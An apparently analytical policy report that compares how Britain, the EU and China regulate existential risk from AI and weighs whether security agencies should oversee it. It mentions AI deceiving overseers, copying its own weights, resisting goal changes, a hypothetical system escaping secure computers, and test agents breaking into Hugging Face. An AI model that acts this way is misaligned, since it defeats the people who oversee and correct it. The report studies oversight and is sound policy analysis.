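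The government's reply was due by 14 November, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reported that the deadline passed with no commitments. Ministers had promised a law on the most advanced models but had repeatedly delayed it. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said the government had described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and feared it would do nothing about systems already in use. Such a bill would have put a version of the proposed division into law, with a new regime for future dangers and the existing regulators for current ones. Individual members of Parliament have tried to go further. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest in a series of their attempts to restrict AI development. Such bills rarely become law without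 the government's support.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and accept checks by independent experts, and offered them the institute's help. The prime minister had taken personal charge of the risk of losing control of AI, but British law still gave nobody the power to stop a developer that refused his requests.

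### The European Union's single law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, covers a far wider range of dangers. It bans a few practices, including some forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them unfairly because of it. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing. National authorities enforce most of these rules, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

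Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Governments insisted on the exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion covers a targeting system built only for war, but if an army subscribes to a chatbot that the public also uses, the developer still has to follow the Act's rules for the public product.

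The exclusion therefore separates civilian from military uses, and leaves existential risk on the civilian side. The AI Office still oversees a general-purpose model for sale in Europe even if the model could help to build a weapon or might resist human control. The Act creates a special class for such models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU's market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

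The Act's introductory notes show that this definition can cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems in keeping a model to human intentions, as well as harmful bias and discrimination. A developer must therefore consider, within a single legal category, dangers that Britain deliberately assigned to different bodies.

The law needs a quick way to identify these models, and uses the amount of computation in their training. It presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each completed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> such steps a second would get there in about 29 days:

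10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10<sup>4</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds

The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so it covers smaller models. A model above it is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it lacks the abilities that create such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This flexibility matters because computation is a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

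Article 55 gives the developers of these models four additional duties:

1. They must evaluate the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the EU, including the sources of those risks.
3. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies.
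4. They must protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has had the ordinary powers of a regulator over some of the most extreme risks in AI policy. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and obtain access for that purpose, if necessary to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel or change it.

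### Loss of control in a code of practice

The Act states the duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security requires developers to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, resistance to having goals changed, and attempts to gain power among the possible causes. An AI system could cause an existential catastrophe in these ways, though the code does not require developers to estimate the chance of extinction.

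A developer that follows the code first sets levels of risk for each danger and decides which it would accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, and compares the remaining risk with those levels. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. Before putting the model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning and evidence. The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or rights. Cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, must first be reported within five days.

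Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that stays out has to show the Commission in another way that it complies with Article 55.

The main weakness is that developers make the first judgement about their own models. They choose the levels of acceptable risk, within the code's criteria, and carry out or commission most of the tests. The AI Office can reject their reasoning only if its staff understand it well enough to find the errors. Because the Act applies to models that reach the European market, the AI Office might also have no clear right to inspect one that a developer kept for its own research.

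We have little basis yet for judging the AI Office's enforcement, because its powers were only four months old in December 2026. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its defence before imposing a fine, and major EU competition cases often take years. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The early months are more likely to consist of requests for information and private discussions than of fines, and outsiders can't easily assess those.

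The AI Office probably lacks some of the security expertise it needs. It can hire people who know how to test models, and in 2025 the Commission invited outside bids worth about €9 million for help evaluating risks including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A scientific panel also advises the office. But the EU has no intelligence service comparable to the NSA or GCHQ, and depends on what member states choose to share. To learn whether a foreign government was trying to steal a model's weights, the AI Office would probably have to ask a national agency, which might refuse in order to protect its sources. Lacking an intelligence service matters much less for loss of control, because the best evidence is usually held by the developer and the AI Office has a legal right to request it.

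### China's overlapping authorities

China's rules start with what AI systems say to the public. Seven authorities jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the group, which included the police ministry and the ministries for industry, science and education. The measures combine political censorship with consumer protection. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that incites people to overthrow the state, and providers must also prevent discrimination, respect privacy and handle users' complaints.

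In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. A technical standard from February 2024, which shows what the assessors look for, lists 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic discrimination and the theft of business secrets. The company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and in a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a sample. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services that pass, and had listed 302 services by the end of 2024.

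Under this system, Chinese officials can keep a product from the public until it passes, a power British regulators lack. However, testing whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers is of little use in judging whether a more capable system would deceive its developers or copy itself. The measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal models.

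A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers loss of control. A national committee on cybersecurity standards issued it in September 2024, and a second edition followed a year later with the CAC's guidance. The first edition included the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, and try to take control from humans. The second made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both discuss the danger alongside biased data, false information, cyberattacks and the use of AI to help make weapons. The framework recommends measures for each risk but isn't binding, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it.

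The Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so the British change of name would be hard to translate. Since 2014 Xi Jinping, China's leader, has promoted a "comprehensive" idea of national security that extends from military defence to the economy, culture and the survival of Communist Party rule. In securitisation theory, making something a security matter takes it out of ordinary politics. But in China a chatbot's political answers are a security matter from the start, so calling human extinction a security matter does little to distinguish it from them.

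The institutions overlap in the same way. The CAC is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs. It can publish rules as a regulator and carry out confidential instructions for the party, so it has features of both a regulator and a national security body. Companies can in principle challenge an official decision, but they have little prospect of overturning one that party leaders support, because Chinese courts are not independent of the party.

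Overlap could help China respond quickly, since the party can order every ministry to act at once. It could also leave no one specifically responsible for loss of control. The CAC has the most influence over AI services, the industry and science ministries support the companies that develop them, and the police and state security ministries deal with criminals and spies. No published rule makes any of them responsible for preventing an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

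### The three arrangements compared

None of the three governments gives existential risk to a defence or intelligence agency. Britain comes nearest to handling present harms and existential risk separately, but its institute and its cyber defence agency cooperate closely, and neither can order a developer to act. The EU has the strongest published powers over loss of control and gives them to a civilian office that must also consider discrimination. China has strong powers over public services but only non-binding guidance on loss of control.

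| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads on present harms | At least 13 existing regulators, including the ICO and Ofcom | National authorities for most uses of AI; the AI Office for general-purpose models | The CAC, with the police and several ministries |
| Who leads on existential risk | The prime minister's office, advised by UK AISI; no body has a legal duty | The AI Office, through the rules on systemic risk and loss of control | No single body; the CAC guides the framework that discusses it |
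| Whether powers are binding | Yes for present harms; UK AISI relies on voluntary access | Yes for both, with fines and the power to withdraw a model | Yes for public services; the framework is advice |
| What is published | Regulators' rules and many decisions; some of UK AISI's research and its letter of November 2026 | The Act and the code; developers' full risk reports go to the AI Office in confidence | Rules, standards and lists of registered services; little about individual assessments |

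## What the division would gain in attention, knowledge and powers

No government has adopted the whole proposal, so the case for it rests mostly on argument. Supporters can claim that regulators would have more time for people AI already hurts, that security bodies know things other testers don't, and that these bodies can act faster than regulators. Each claim depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

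### The distraction argument

The argument about attention has three premises:

1. Regulators and legislators have limited staff, money and time.
2. Existential risk takes up some of these resources, so present harms get less.
3. If security bodies took over existential risk, the resources would return to present harms.

The 2023 Nature editorial put the second premise bluntly when it concluded, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, quotes this passage in order to criticise it. Brookings relied more on the first premise, and defended its preference for present harms partly by pointing to "increasingly limited resources". That point doesn't depend on Brookings' outdated forecast about dangerous systems, because an agency has a limited number of investigators however soon superhuman AI arrives.

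Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) critique the second in detail in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They consider four ways in which talk of existential risk might draw attention away from present harms. Such talk might feed hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to focus on laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each, they ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

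Investment shows why they ask all three questions. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than fear of extinction, and companies could spend some of the money on fixing existing faults.

The fourth effect matters most for governments. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Since then, California has enacted SB 53 on catastrophic risk, and Trump has revoked Biden's order. California therefore passed laws on both kinds of danger within about a year, so acting on one did not prevent it from acting on the other.

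Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence for distraction is largely lacking. Their evidence includes steady or growing interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, and continued funding for organisations in the field. This is weak evidence, because interest and funding might have grown faster without the competition. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias and abusive language from training data may be a priority for someone worried about present harms but nearly useless against a system that escapes control. One of the group, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the question because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

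### What the survey experiments found

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only the results they like.

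Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

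The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11* |
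| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

The asterisks account for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, and anyone who tests that many will probably find a few effects by chance, so they also analysed their results by a stricter standard. By that standard, the headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. In February they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

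The fall of 0.42 in May best supports the distraction argument. After the correction, the probability of getting a result at least that large by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual limit of 5%. The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and every participant rated every statement instead of one of each kind. June is therefore the better guide, though one narrowly non-significant result and one null result don't rule out a small effect. The participants also read five headlines only once, so neither result can show what years of alarming coverage might do.

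### From public concern to budgets and laws

A more basic difficulty is that participants in the experiments could raise their rating of one concern without lowering another, while an institution with fixed resources cannot give more attention to everything. A legislature with one free afternoon for a hearing on AI has to choose a subject, and an inspector who can open only one more case this month has to choose which.

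Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise cites the study only as evidence against distraction in individuals. It describes the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

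Direct evidence on those effects is limited, but there are some budget figures in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the defence think tank CNAS on how the American government should prepare for AI's dangers. NIST received just under $1.1 billion in the 2025 financial year, of which its AI testing centre, CAISI, got only $10 million to $20 million. At the lower figure, CAISI accounted for about 0.00014% of the federal budget. Abolishing it would free very little money for the regulators who handle discrimination or fraud, and existential risk is only part of what it studies.

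A few experts or a minister's time may be harder to replace than money. But in the clearest example so far of an institution setting a present harm aside, the British government decided that UK AISI would not focus on bias because it had narrowed the institute's task to security. Dividing the work can itself leave fewer people studying a present harm, unless the regulators who take it on have enough staff.

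The third premise is the weakest. A regulator gains time by giving up existential risk only if its staff were working on it, and an office that investigates unfair lending probably has nobody doing so. Legislators would gain little, because they would still have to pass laws and budgets for both kinds of work. The premise is more plausible for an office with both duties, such as the EU's AI Office, where an alarming test result could pull staff away from discrimination complaints for months. A protected budget for complaints would prevent this, but the office could have one without transferring existential risk to a security agency.

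Tokson and colleagues go further and argue that the two concerns support the same rules. They give several examples:

- **Red teaming**, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal abusive outputs. It can also reveal how easily someone can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains.
- **Liability** for the harm a product causes encourages careful testing, whether the product is a self-driving car or something more powerful.
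- **Rules on company ownership and management** help to make laboratories obey the law, and may also discourage them from racing to release unsafe models.

They also give a political reason, which is that legislators can amend an existing law on present harms to deal with a new danger more easily than they can start from scratch. People who care little about discrimination or privacy may in turn support such a law because they fear catastrophe.

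The argument for shared rules is strongest for companies that build general-purpose models, because a single inspection can look for several faults and two agencies inspecting the same model separately would repeat much of the work. The argument is weaker for businesses that use AI. Tokson and colleagues accept that many uses need their own rules, and a lender's loan software may never pose a risk to human survival.

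The political reason is less certain. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They found that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of existential risk draws less public attention away from present harms than the Nature editorial warned, but it also brings less support for regulation than Tokson and colleagues hoped.

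### A nuclear safeguard that needed secrets

The argument about knowledge has better evidence. To find out whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers must know which details would help. Governments keep many of those details secret, so an ordinary regulator could not write a good test. It might fail a model for repeating textbook physics, or pass one that had revealed something important.

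The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on this problem. Anthropic explained that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes the risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. They built the safeguard in stages:

1. From April 2024, NNSA experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.
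2. After a year of such tests, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern the development of nuclear weapons.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones.
4. To test it, they used more than 300 invented prompts instead of customers' conversations, which protected the customers' privacy. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

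The NNSA therefore supplied the knowledge of what was dangerous, while Anthropic supplied the model, the engineering and the customer traffic the classifier now runs on, and neither could easily have done the other's part.

Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gave more detail: the classifier caught 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons, missed 5.2%, and never flagged a harmless one. These are good results, but the test was small. If both reports describe the same test, the 4% of wrong answers were all missed weapons queries, so those queries made up roughly three quarters of the prompts:

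0.04 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.77

That would leave about 70 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about an even chance of making no mistake on 70 of them. The same classifier would flag 10,000 of a million harmless real conversations about reactors, history homework or cancer treatment. Anthropic said that early experience with real conversations was encouraging, but described it only in general terms.

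The partnership was also voluntary, and a political dispute soon threatened it. In early 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 4 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the company saw this as punishment in a contract dispute. Salem noted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department had begun reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, which put the nuclear work in doubt.

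Trump's order applied to civilian agencies too, so a civilian tester with a voluntary agreement would have been just as exposed. A legal duty to test models would protect the work better, whichever kind of body had it.

### Whether a civilian tester would do as well

A civilian agency could still lead. It can hire people with security clearances, give them secure rooms and computers, and borrow specialists from the NNSA or the NSA. The NNSA is itself part of a largely civilian department. The test depends on who may see the secrets, and a government can decide that separately from who runs the programme.

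CAISI and UK AISI already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access to the company's systems at several stages of development. The company praised governments' expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence, though both institutes belonged to civilian ministries at the time. Egan and colleagues report that the institutes found weaknesses in the company's defences against jailbreaks and helped it improve its monitoring.

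Egan and colleagues accept most of the argument about knowledge, writing that some weapons risks can be tested thoroughly only with government expertise and classified data. Yet they want CAISI to lead the federal work on AI risk, with the security agencies contributing knowledge of their own fields. Their proposal comes from a defence think tank, whose staff might be expected to favour the Pentagon.

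CAISI could not do this on its 2025 budget. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year, made up of $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The total is about 0.05% of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. CAISI's existing money includes $10 million awarded in 2024 from a federal technology fund that usually expects repayment within five years.

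Pay is another obstacle. The best-paid position in NIST's budget for AI evaluation offered $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. The proposed budget assumes salaries of $190,000, close to the federal maximum, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Moving the work to the Pentagon or the NSA would not obviously help, since they also compete with AI companies for the same people.

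A security-minded tester might also neglect loss of control. The proposed staff list includes ten cyber experts, ten biology experts and ten people to monitor Chinese Communist Party influence in models, but no specialists in loss of control. The report calls loss of control a potential danger, and some of the 20 general evaluators and AI scientists could work on it, but nobody on the list would have it as their main job.

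Secrets matter less outside the nuclear field. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that openly available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, including the poison ricin, to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Governments may still know which groups want biological weapons and how close they are to making them, so intelligence helps to estimate the threat even when scientists can measure a model's abilities without it.

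Government secrets help even less with loss of control because, as Egan and colleagues observe, AI companies hold the deepest knowledge of how models work and fail. Security institutions can contribute in other ways. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on ways to understand and control AI systems. But DARPA is contributing money and technical skill, which civilian science agencies also have.

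A better argument for keeping security bodies separate is that companies may speak more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. According to Egan and colleagues, lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess weapons risks, because helping might invite liability or regulation. To encourage companies to share information about cybersecurity, American law has barred regulators from using what they voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. One of the laws providing this protection lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November.

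The argument supports some limits on sharing information with regulators, but not complete separation, because a regulator that never hears of a fault cannot make the company fix it. In aviation and nuclear power, officials regularly interview a company's employees, who may report problems that their managers would prefer to keep quiet. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends the same practice for AI. The paper also proposes government auditors working inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who work for a civilian regulator.

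### What fast powers can reach

The argument about powers starts from the slowness of ordinary regulation. A new federal rule often takes two or three years, including about 60 days for public comments. AI can change a great deal in that time. Egan and colleagues note that the length of software tasks AI could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the resulting plan. But security institutions can sometimes act within days.

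Regulators can sometimes move faster. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", for instance when delay would be against the public interest, and issue a temporary rule at once. Courts and critics watch this exception closely because agencies have overused it. Congress can also act quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it negotiated and passed a large economic rescue for the pandemic in slightly over a week. But nobody can count on either of them acting before a dangerous model spreads.

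The main question is whether national security powers apply to existential risk from AI. Most of them exist to deal with foreigners, military supplies or the government's own computers.

| Power | What it allows | Does it reach a danger inside an American company? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners receive a technology | Partly; it can cut off foreign customers and staff, but not Americans |
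| Defense Production Act | The president can demand information from industry and put defence orders first | Yes for information; power to stop a project is doubtful |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | After declaring an emergency, the president can block or regulate dealings with foreigners | Only if the threat comes largely from abroad |
| Emergency directives from CISA, the cyber defence agency | CISA can make civilian federal agencies repair or disconnect software within days | No; it could protect federal networks, but not control the developer |
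| Supply chain risk designation | The Pentagon can keep itself and its contractors from using a company's products | Partly; it costs the company sales but doesn't stop its research |
| Intelligence collection abroad | Agencies can look for foreign AI projects and plots to steal models | Mostly no; it may identify a thief, but not a company's own runaway system |

Export controls have had the most dramatic effect so far, leading to the suspension of Fable 5, but a company that could check its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The Commerce Department holds this power, so the government can also use it without putting a security body in charge.

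The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, comes closest to giving the government power over domestic laboratories. Section 705 allows the president to order assessments of an industry and to demand information from companies by subpoena if national defence requires it. The government carried out 17 such assessments between 2018 and 2024. In October 2023 Biden issued an order that used the act to make developers of powerful models report regularly to the government. Critics objected that he was using a defence law to regulate private industry in peacetime, and Trump ended the requirement when he revoked the order. The act's main powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress had not renewed them by 1 November, so a division responsible for preventing extinction could not count on having them.

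Presidents have relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976. They have used it to impose sanctions and to keep Russian ships out of American ports. The Commerce Department also proposed using it to make cloud computing companies check who their foreign customers are. But the act covers only emergencies that arise "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".

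A scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* shows the limits of these powers. An American company uses a new AI system to speed up its research tenfold. Tests suggest that the system will soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's secure computers, but the managers continue because they fear a less careful competitor. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. The officials who follow AI are mostly thinking about misuse and competition with China.

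An intelligence service watching foreign laboratories would see nothing unusual. Export controls might stop the company's foreign staff from using the system, but not its American staff. The economic powers law would require a foreign source of danger, and there is none. If the Defense Production Act were in force, officials could demand the test results, but someone would first have to tell them the results existed. Even then, none of the powers in the table would clearly let them order the company to switch the system off.

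Security bodies can also lack powers that regulators have. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious computer breaches. The board examined how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and publicly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. But unlike the FTC, it could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and companies became reluctant to help with its later inquiry into breaches of telephone networks. It had completed only three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

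Congress could fill these gaps with a law that let officials demand test results and halt a dangerous project within hours. It would then have to decide who should hold these powers. A civilian agency could use them as quickly as a security body, so speed alone would not settle the choice. Egan and colleagues want the White House science office to work with CAISI and other agencies now to plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case voluntary cooperation fails. They also propose a standing group on AI and national security, led jointly by the science office and the National Security Council, to prepare the government's options before an emergency. Security officials would thus share the lead with civilians and rely on a civilian centre for technical advice.

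## What the division would cost in openness and independence

Government secrets helped the NNSA and Anthropic build a safeguard against nuclear misuse, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking a government's work. If security bodies led on existential risk, they might make mistakes that nobody else could notice. They also want powerful AI for their own use, which could lead them to tolerate dangers they ought to stop.

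The objection about secrecy depends on a prediction that security bodies would classify or otherwise withhold the thresholds, tests and results. Researchers could then not find errors in the tests, companies could not tell what the government expected of them, and judges would have little to review. The objection also depends on whether these losses outweigh the protection that secrecy gives. The best evidence on both points comes from the American framework for reviewing new models, which officials completed in August 2026 and have not published.

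### Seven unpublished pages

Executive Order 14409 required the benchmark for hacking ability to be classified, but not the framework for how developers and the government deal with each other. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was ready and declined to describe it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official added that unclassified documents were not necessarily ones "we are going to broadcast" to everyone.

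The largest companies already knew more about the framework than other developers did. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Other developers had to rely on leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A start-up that read this could not tell whether the framework would cover its next model.

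The public learns even less about individual reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even confirm that a review took place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but he didn't say what the testers looked for or found.

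Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the NSA's judgement of it. The NSA applies the "covered frontier model" label using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest, and it may not tell the developer the result.

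On 9 September, 28 organisations led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked to see the standards, requirements and operational details. They warned that sharing the framework with only the biggest companies could entrench those companies' models. They also thought Congress should be able to read it before writing its own rules.

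Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which they took part, and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not for the classified benchmark or thresholds. It sued four agencies for the records on 1 September.

The government answered on 30 October that it would release nothing. The index that came with the refusal lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies about the trusted partners cleared for early access. The last, withheld as privileged, is a draft executive order that discusses the legal authority.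 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

The government is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's suggestion in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the seven pages may include some classified details, and a judge could then order the rest released. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

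### Who loses when the rules are secret

The harm to companies is the easiest to see. Protect Democracy reports that in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that led the company to suspend Fable 5. Anthropic could not have anticipated the directive from any published rule. But the directive relied on export controls rather than the framework, so publishing the framework would help companies only if officials followed it when they were alarmed. In August a group of senators asked for the standards behind such restrictions and were willing to receive part of the answer in a classified annex, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

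The courts can do a little more than the objection suggests, because a judge can read secret records in private and decide whether the government may keep them secret. But that ruling would determine only who may see the framework, not whether the NSA was right about a model. To contest a label, a company would have to learn that it had one and then show that the label broke a law or violated its rights, which would be difficult while the programme is officially voluntary.

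Researchers' loss of information about the government's tests would matter most for existential risk, because a flawed test could miss a model that people cannot stop. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company and two outside groups published detailed accounts of the failure within about six weeks. Protect Democracy complained that people working on remedies still could not know whether the government's review looked for this kind of failure. If it does not, an outsider could have pointed out the omission in August, had the government published what it tests for.

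It is less clear that security bodies caused the secrecy. A White House office, rather than the NSA, answered the records request, and CAISI, a civilian centre, has also become less open. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the two institutions work together, with CAISI publishing what it could. By November the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics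 feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

Civilian control therefore does not guarantee openness, although the British government published UK AISI's warning in the same month. The American episode may still support a weaker version of the objection, that treating AI as a security matter makes civilian bodies secretive too. The timing fits, since the reports about CAISI appeared a week after Trump signed the order, but timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

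### The case for keeping tests secret

A defender of secrecy can reply that if the government published the hacking tasks a model must complete to count as dangerous, criminals would learn which attacks officials worry about most. Developers could also train a model to fail those tasks but still complete similar ones. Schools keep exam papers secret for a similar reason, although they publish the syllabus.

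This reply justifies hiding the questions and answers, but not the deadlines, the right of appeal or the qualifications of a trusted partner. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Export rules have long kept thresholds public and methods of assessment classified, as Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* observes.

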